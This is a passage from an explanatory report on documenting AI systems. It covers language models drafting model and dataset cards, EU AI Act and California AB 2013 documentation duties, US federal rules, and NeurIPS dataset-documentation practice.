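On average, the ten language models filled in more than 70 percent of the fields about a model's basic details and performance, but fewer than half of those about ethical considerations. The best of the ten missed 21 percent of all the fields in model cards. It had also picked out the passages for the reference cards, which may have raised its score. Three other language models rated the quality of a sample of the cards, and they gave all ten lower marks for dataset cards than for model cards. Zhang and colleagues say this is because papers tend to describe a dataset only briefly while discussing something else.

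The three models' drafts agreed unusually closely on ethical considerations. Zhang and colleagues found that this was mostly because the sources contained so little about ethics that all three models produced similar filler. A company that ran several models and trusted whatever their drafts agreed on would therefore be most confident in the ethics section, where it had the least information.

Both tests used language models from 2025. Newer ones will probably copy numbers more accurately and overlook less in a long paper, but they will not find a result that the developers never recorded. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to check. Their system attaches a quotation and a confidence rating to each draft answer, which should make checking quicker. These help less with omissions, because a reviewer first has to realize that something is missing.

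### Should software answer the questions?

Many of the practitioners Heger and colleagues interviewed wanted software to fill in as much of the documentation as possible. This would save effort, and some expected it to be more accurate. It would also keep the answers current. One said that if they read a two-year-old datasheet, they would not have "the greatest confidence that the content in there is still current".

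Gebru and colleagues chose not to automate datasheets because they wanted dataset creators to think about each stage of the work while they could still change it. A program that describes the finished dataset runs too late to prompt such changes. Microsoft's reason for not automating datasheets is that they record information only the creators know and often forget. Software that searches a company's files cannot recover this information if nobody wrote it down.

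Google's teams were similarly divided. The people who wrote data cards kept asking for automation, while readers strongly objected to automating answers that contained assumptions or explained a decision.

The evidence does not clearly favour either side. The team that built the biographies dataset reconsidered its work because of the card, as Gebru and colleagues had hoped. But the practitioners in Heger and colleagues' study also answered by hand, and they did not connect the questions with responsible AI until an interviewer raised it. Writing by hand gives people a chance to reflect, but many do not take it. A long manual form may also put a busy team off writing anything, so that it loses this chance.

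Heger and colleagues propose that software handle simple facts and people make the judgements. A program could extract basic details, attach privacy and legal approvals, and warn the team when an answer may be out of date. Pushkarna and colleagues similarly would automate many of the statistics and technical details and leave people to explain the reasons behind them.

This works well for most of the speech recogniser's card. Software can fill in the version, the date, the number of test calls and the overall error rate of 5 percent, while an engineer explains which help lines the product suits. The 14 percent error rate for second-language speakers is harder to classify. It is a fact, but it exists only because somebody judged that language background mattered and had the calls labelled. Once the calls are labelled, software can recalculate the figure for every new version, which would keep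 the card from going out of date. Without the labels, the software will produce a card with an accurate overall rate of 5 percent and no sign that anything is missing. People therefore need to choose which groups to measure before automating the numbers.

The compromise also removes only the easy work. Suppose a card takes ten hours and software saves six of them. The team could spend those six hours on testing, or its manager could assign them to the next product. Tools do not change what managers reward. If the hours went to the next product, the fairness section would be as thin as before, but the rest of the card would look more complete. The "trust junk" experiment suggests that accurate but irrelevant details can make people less critical of a discriminatory model.

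No study appears to have compared teams that start with a blank form to those that start with a machine-generated draft. A bad draft might prompt an engineer to correct it, or the engineer might accept it without thinking it through.

Language models may be more useful for generating questions than for answering them. The program that Nahar and colleagues tested wrote stories about possible harm and left people to decide what applied to their own projects. Similarly, if the speech company recorded that it had tested 10,000 calls, a documentation tool could prompt the team for the number of callers who were second-language speakers, and keep the question open until someone answered.

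A drafting tool cannot report the results of a fairness test that nobody ran. If the speech company had never split its test calls by speaker group, the best a program could write about second-language speakers is that the information is missing. It might instead write that accuracy "may vary between speakers", which is true of nearly every speech recogniser and does not help the housing office. Software with access to the recogniser and labelled calls could run the comparison itself, which would be far more useful than more text. The company would still have to label the calls, which in this example would take one person about four weeks. Software could guess each caller's background from the recording instead, but the error rates would then be reliable only if the guesses were accurate.

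## Do laws, buyers and publishers make teams document?

Rules do lead teams to write more documents, especially once a regulator can fine companies that don't comply. But most rules in force in December 2026 concern what went into a model, and few require figures on how well it works for different groups. The European Union has passed a law requiring accuracy figures by group for systems such as CV sorters, but companies do not have to comply until December 2027.

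Who will read a required document also matters. A regulator wants evidence that the company followed the rules, while a colleague or customer wants to know whether the system suits a particular job. Both may need the same test results, but a company that writes only for the regulator can leave its customers no better informed.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the law's heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or helps decide who gets a loan. The company that makes such a system must write technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and must keep the documentation up to date. Under *Article 11*, in the Commission's online text of the Act, the documentation is for national authorities and "notified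 bodies", independent organisations that governments approve to inspect products. Smaller companies can use a simplified form.

*Annex IV* lists what the file must contain. Several items are close to what the inventors of datasheets and model cards wanted:

- "datasheets" describing the training data, including where the company got the data and how it selected and labelled them;
- the reasons for the main design choices, with any assumptions about the people on whom customers will use the system;
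- the measures used to test for potentially discriminatory impacts;
- the system's accuracy for specific groups of people;
- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

The signed reports go further than Mitchell and colleagues' template because they would show what a company knew before launch. The annex is less exact than the template about groups. It does not mention combinations of groups, and it requires datasheets to cover only the "main characteristics" of the data, so a company could write one without giving the share of women or older people.

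*Article 13* requires suppliers to give buyers separate instructions for use that they can understand, but these must include performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". Suppose a CV sorter wrongly rejects 6 percent of qualified applicants under 50 and 15 percent of those over 50. Both figures belong in the file for the authorities, but an employer who bought the software would see them only if the supplier thought they belonged in the instructions too. The supplier would find it hard to justify leaving out a gap that large, but someone would first have to notice the omission.

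For most of these uses, including hiring, credit and education, *Article 43*, as it stood before amendments in 2026, has suppliers check their own work through "internal control", with no outside inspector. But makers of biometric systems such as face recognition can assess themselves only if they have followed official technical standards in full, and hardly any of those standards exist yet.

The housing office's speech recogniser probably falls outside these requirements, because transcribing callers' speech is not among the Commission's examples of high-risk uses, though software that decided who qualified for housing support might well count as high-risk. The supplier could therefore go on publishing only its overall error rate of 5 percent.

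### Why nobody has to comply yet

Suppliers of hiring, credit and similar systems originally had until August 2026 to have an Annex IV file. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the deadline to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the deadline is now 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, no company is legally obliged to have the file, so compliance cannot yet be measured.

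The official reason for the delay is that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance harder than expected. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A company that wanted to prepare early would have to guess what an authority would accept as an adequate discrimination test.

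A system already on the market when the rules start to apply needs no file unless its design later changes significantly, although suppliers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that starts selling a CV sorter to private employers in November 2027 could therefore avoid the requirement by leaving the design alone, which gives suppliers a reason to put off improvements.

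Some who dislike the delay also think the rules are too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that, because the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes, companies will face the same excessive burden later.

At least one of the changes matters for fairness testing. The Act already allowed suppliers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends that permission, with the same safeguards, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the makers and users of other AI. Many practitioners Andrus and colleagues interviewed could not test by race because their companies feared privacy law. Such companies now have a clearer legal basis in Europe, although they must still persuade people to share the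 data.

Under the amended law, public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law request a company's documentation from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products. The authority must obtain it from the company if necessary. If the CV sorter rejected an older applicant, an equality body investigating her complaint could request the file this way, though she could not demand it herself.

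### Language models and other general-purpose models

The EU did not postpone its rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Since August 2025, *Article 53* has required their developers to produce three documents:

- a technical file, including test results, for authorities that request it;
- information for companies that build products on the model, so that they understand what it can and cannot do;
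- a public summary of the content used for training.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and basic details public, need only write the summary. The exception is a model powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Many other models on Hugging Face do specific jobs and are not general-purpose. The Act therefore probably does little to improve the thin model cards that auditors have found there.

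In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. Its *Transparency Chapter* (2025) has three measures and a form, the *Model Documentation Form*, for compiling the first two documents. Crosses beside each item on the form show who should receive it. Developers give companies that build on the model the items marked for them without being asked, but authorities have to request theirs through the Commission's AI Office and state the legal basis and purpose.

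One form thus produces both a file for regulators and a document that engineers at other companies can use, but neither has to contain much about fairness. Annex XI, the Act's minimum list for the authorities, includes methods for detecting biases in the training data "where applicable", while Annex XII, the list for companies building on the model, does not mention bias. A company making medical software would be entitled to know the maximum length of text the model accepts. It could argue that it is also entitled to know how well the model handles different dialects, because Article 53 requires a "good understanding" of the model's limitations, but no item in Annex XII specifies whether this information must be included.

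The stricter duties on safety risks apply mainly to the largest models. Chae and colleagues point out that the EU's threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, and that a separate California law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10²⁶. They want a minimum level of disclosure for every model.

### From five public summaries to eighty

The public summary is the best available test of what enforcement does, because researchers have counted the results. Developers have had to publish one for each new model since 2 August 2025. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the summary must appear on the developer's website and wherever the developer distributes the model, by the day the model goes on the EU market. But the AI Office could not enforce this duty until 2 August 2026.

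Companies mostly ignored the requirement to publish summaries of their training content in its first months. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, published in December 2025 by the European digital policy organisation Open Future, found that OpenAI and Google had released major new models with only very brief descriptions of the training data in their model cards. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found five summaries by 12 January.

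Five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 public summaries. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL noted that many more developers had now published summaries, and estimated that another 20 models should have had one. AIAL later counted 80 summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*.

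The legal duty was the same in January as in August. The most obvious difference is that by August the AI Office could impose fines, and a rise from 5 to 39 is large enough to suggest that many companies had waited to comply until they could be fined. However, the number of models on the market also grew during those months, and the researchers may have become better at finding summaries.

AIAL scored the summaries for transparency and usefulness and often found vague and incomplete information, some of it hard to access. The AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied. This is difficult because the law requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary, and the official guidance does not explain how to judge whether a summary meets that standard.

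Better summaries might still do little for fairness. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as a way to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. A novelist could use a list of sources to check whether a model was trained on her books, but the list would offer at best a hint about whether the model gives worse answers to people who write in non-standard English.

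### What California's summaries leave out

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, counts twelve categories of required information, including the types of data, how the developer obtained and cleaned them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. The categories do not include test results. The statute names no agency to check the summaries and sets no specific penalty.

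Orr describes early compliance as broad and vague at best. OpenAI's summary, for example, lists publicly available internet sources, data licensed from other companies, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. That description would fit most large language models. A copyright holder cannot tell from it whether OpenAI used her work, and nobody can use such summaries to compare how different training datasets might affect particular groups.

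Companies have reasons to be vague. Copyright holders are suing AI developers and could use a precise list of sources against them in court. xAI challenged AB 2013, arguing that the law compels it to speak and forces it to reveal trade secrets. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing. Nobody appears to have counted and scored the California summaries as AIAL did the European ones, so the evidence on compliance is mostly individual examples.

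Orr thinks these laws require the wrong kind of information, and that more detail would not fix this. A list of contents does not explain why a company included some data and left out the rest. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, programs that collect pages for training, but outsiders do not know how the crawlers select pages. Research on other crawlers suggests that selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Documentation written afterwards also tends to turn a messy series of decisions into a tidy story, which hides the points where somebody could have objected.

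Miceli and colleagues made much the same complaint about datasheets for labelled images, and it is a good reason to ask for more than a list of sources. But Orr goes a little too far in doubting the value of finer detail without the reasons behind it. If the speech company disclosed that 3 percent of its training recordings came from second-language speakers, the housing office would have a strong reason to ask for test results, even without knowing why the company collected so few.

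### Federal rules in the United States

The federal requirement closest to a model card is in health care. In a rule finalised in December 2023, the Department of Health and Human Services required makers of certified health-record software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply. A hospital might use such a tool to identify patients likely to develop sepsis. These pieces of information include how well the training data represent different groups, what the developer did to make the tool's output fair, and how fair its predictions were on test data. The rule lets the developer choose how to measure fairness.

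Hospitals have had access to this information since January 2025. It is written for the people who use the tool and, unlike the EU's instructions for buyers, must cover fairness. In December 2025, however, the department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of wider cuts to its rules for health software.

The same month, the federal government started asking its suppliers for model cards. Memorandum M-26-04 from the White House Office of Management and Budget tells agencies buying large language models to obtain basic documentation from the supplier, such as a model, system or data card and an acceptable use policy. The Sofia labelling company had no such pressure from its customers.

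But suppliers document what their customers ask for. The memorandum implements an executive order against "woke AI", and agencies are supposed to use the documents to check that models are truthful and ideologically neutral. A supplier could meet that request with a model card that covers political slant but not whether the model works equally well for deaf users or second-language speakers. An agency that wanted those results would have to ask for them.

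### Conferences and journals

Researchers who publish datasets face milder pressure. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has had a separate track for dataset papers since 2021. It encourages authors to attach documentation that follows a framework such as datasheets. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) examined 232 papers from the track's first three years and found that 91 percent had such documentation attached.

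They compared these papers with 4,041 from two general scientific journals that publish descriptions of datasets, mostly outside machine learning. A program built around a language model searched each paper and any attachments for particular kinds of information.

| Information in the paper | NeurIPS track | Journals |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how far the data generalise | 65% | 8% |
| Social concerns, such as bias or privacy | 58% | 12% |
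| Plans for maintaining the dataset | 54% | 0.4% |
| Demographic profile of the people in the data | 38% | 64% |
| Profile of the people who collected the data | 3% | 4% |
| Profile of the people who labelled the data | 2% | 4% |

The journal figures for social concerns and demographic profiles cover only datasets about people, and those for labellers only datasets that somebody labelled.

The first three rows suggest that asking authors about limits and harms gets many of them to write something. But the researchers compared two kinds of publication, rather than one publication before and after a rule, so they cannot show how much the conference's guidance contributed. Machine-learning researchers had also been arguing about biased datasets for years, and many might have mentioned the subject anyway. In the journals, the share of papers discussing limits on generalisation rose from 3 percent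 in 2016 to 12 percent in 2022.

A difference between the two journals is some evidence that guidelines matter. In *Scientific Data*, 12 percent of papers discussed limits on generalisation, compared with 0.7 percent in *Data in Brief*. *Scientific Data* recommends a "Usage Notes" section, and 61 percent of its papers that discussed these limits did so at least partly there. *Data in Brief* recommends different sections. Almost every paper in both journals included what the submission guidelines explicitly request, such as recommended uses. Rondina and colleagues saw the same pattern on dataset websites.

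In the lower half of the table, a smaller share of NeurIPS authors than journal authors gave the age, sex or other characteristics of the people in their data, although more of them discussed social concerns. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues think this is because the journals publish many medical datasets, and medical researchers routinely describe their patients. That seems likely, and if so, a long-standing professional habit did more for this part of the documentation than a recent recommendation. A table of who is in a dataset is usually more useful to someone choosing training data than a paragraph acknowledging that the data may be biased.

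The study, like most of the audits of Hugging Face, recorded only whether information was present. The researchers noticed that much of the NeurIPS documentation was sparse and that authors using the same framework reported different things. The 25 datasets that Bhardwaj and colleagues scored also came from NeurIPS, and their creators struggled to apply ordinary principles of data curation, such as deciding in advance which data to keep and why.

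In 2025 the track began requiring authors to submit a machine-readable description of each new dataset in the Croissant format, but the format's fields on bias remain optional.

### A file for a regulator or a page for a colleague?

| Rule and who must comply | Main reader | Results by group? | Who checks | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical file: makers of high-risk systems | Authorities | Yes | Mostly the maker; authorities can inspect | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
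| EU instructions for use: the same makers | Buyers | "When appropriate" | As above | As above |
| EU model file: makers of general-purpose models | Authorities, on request | Not specifically | AI Office | In force |
| EU information for builders: the same makers | Companies building on the model | Not specifically | AI Office | In force |
| EU training summary: the same makers | The public | No | AI Office | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
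| California AB 2013: makers of generative AI | The public | No | No agency named | In force; xAI is appealing |
| US health-software rule: makers of certified software | Hospital staff | Fairness measures on test data | Certification bodies | Removal proposed in December 2025 |
| US purchasing memorandum: suppliers of language models | Federal buyers | No | The agency buying | Issued December 2025 |
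| NeurIPS dataset track: authors | Reviewers and researchers | No | Reviewers | In force |

People who do this work inside companies often welcome regulation because it helps them get time and money from their leaders. Deng and colleagues suggest that a law can have this effect before it applies, since companies that expect one start hiring and training people. They advise policymakers to make use of this early effect. If they are right, postponing a deadline can delay preparation even when nobody was ready to meet it, because a manager who was about to pay for labelled test data in 2026 can now leave the decision until 2027.

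Critics worry that the money spent on documentation may achieve little. Miceli and colleagues feared that teams would complete the paperwork without reflection, and Orr borrows the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's phrase "transparency theater" for disclosures that make a show of compliance without making anyone accountable. Deng and colleagues share some of this concern and want regulators to put real accountability ahead of procedure. Once a document can be used in court, lawyers will review it before release, and they have little reason to keep frank remarks that the law does not require.

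The European summaries partly support both sides. Many more documents appeared after the threat of fines, but many of them were vague. Their quality seems to depend largely on how precisely a rule defines what a document must contain. A cautious lawyer can meet a requirement for a "high-level summary" with a few general sentences. This is much harder when the rule requires accuracy by group, because omitting the figures is itself a breach, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to want the test run. The company can still choose convenient groups, though the missing technical standards might have limited that choice.

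A legal duty to report results could also ease suppliers' fear of going first, which François and colleagues blame for the secrecy around software that detects child abuse images. If every supplier has to report its results, none looks worse merely for having measured them. This works only if customers can see the figures. When Annex IV takes effect, every maker of CV-sorting software will need accuracy figures by group, but employers may still be unable to compare products because the complete figures will be in files for the authorities.

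Engineers may write more openly about a fault in a confidential file, because competitors and journalists will not read it. The difficulty is getting the important parts to the buyer as well. Annex IV helps a little by requiring the technical file to include the instructions that the supplier gave its customers. An inspector who opens the CV sorter's file would find both the 15 percent error rate for older applicants and the instructions given to the employer, and could ask the supplier why the instructions omit that figure.
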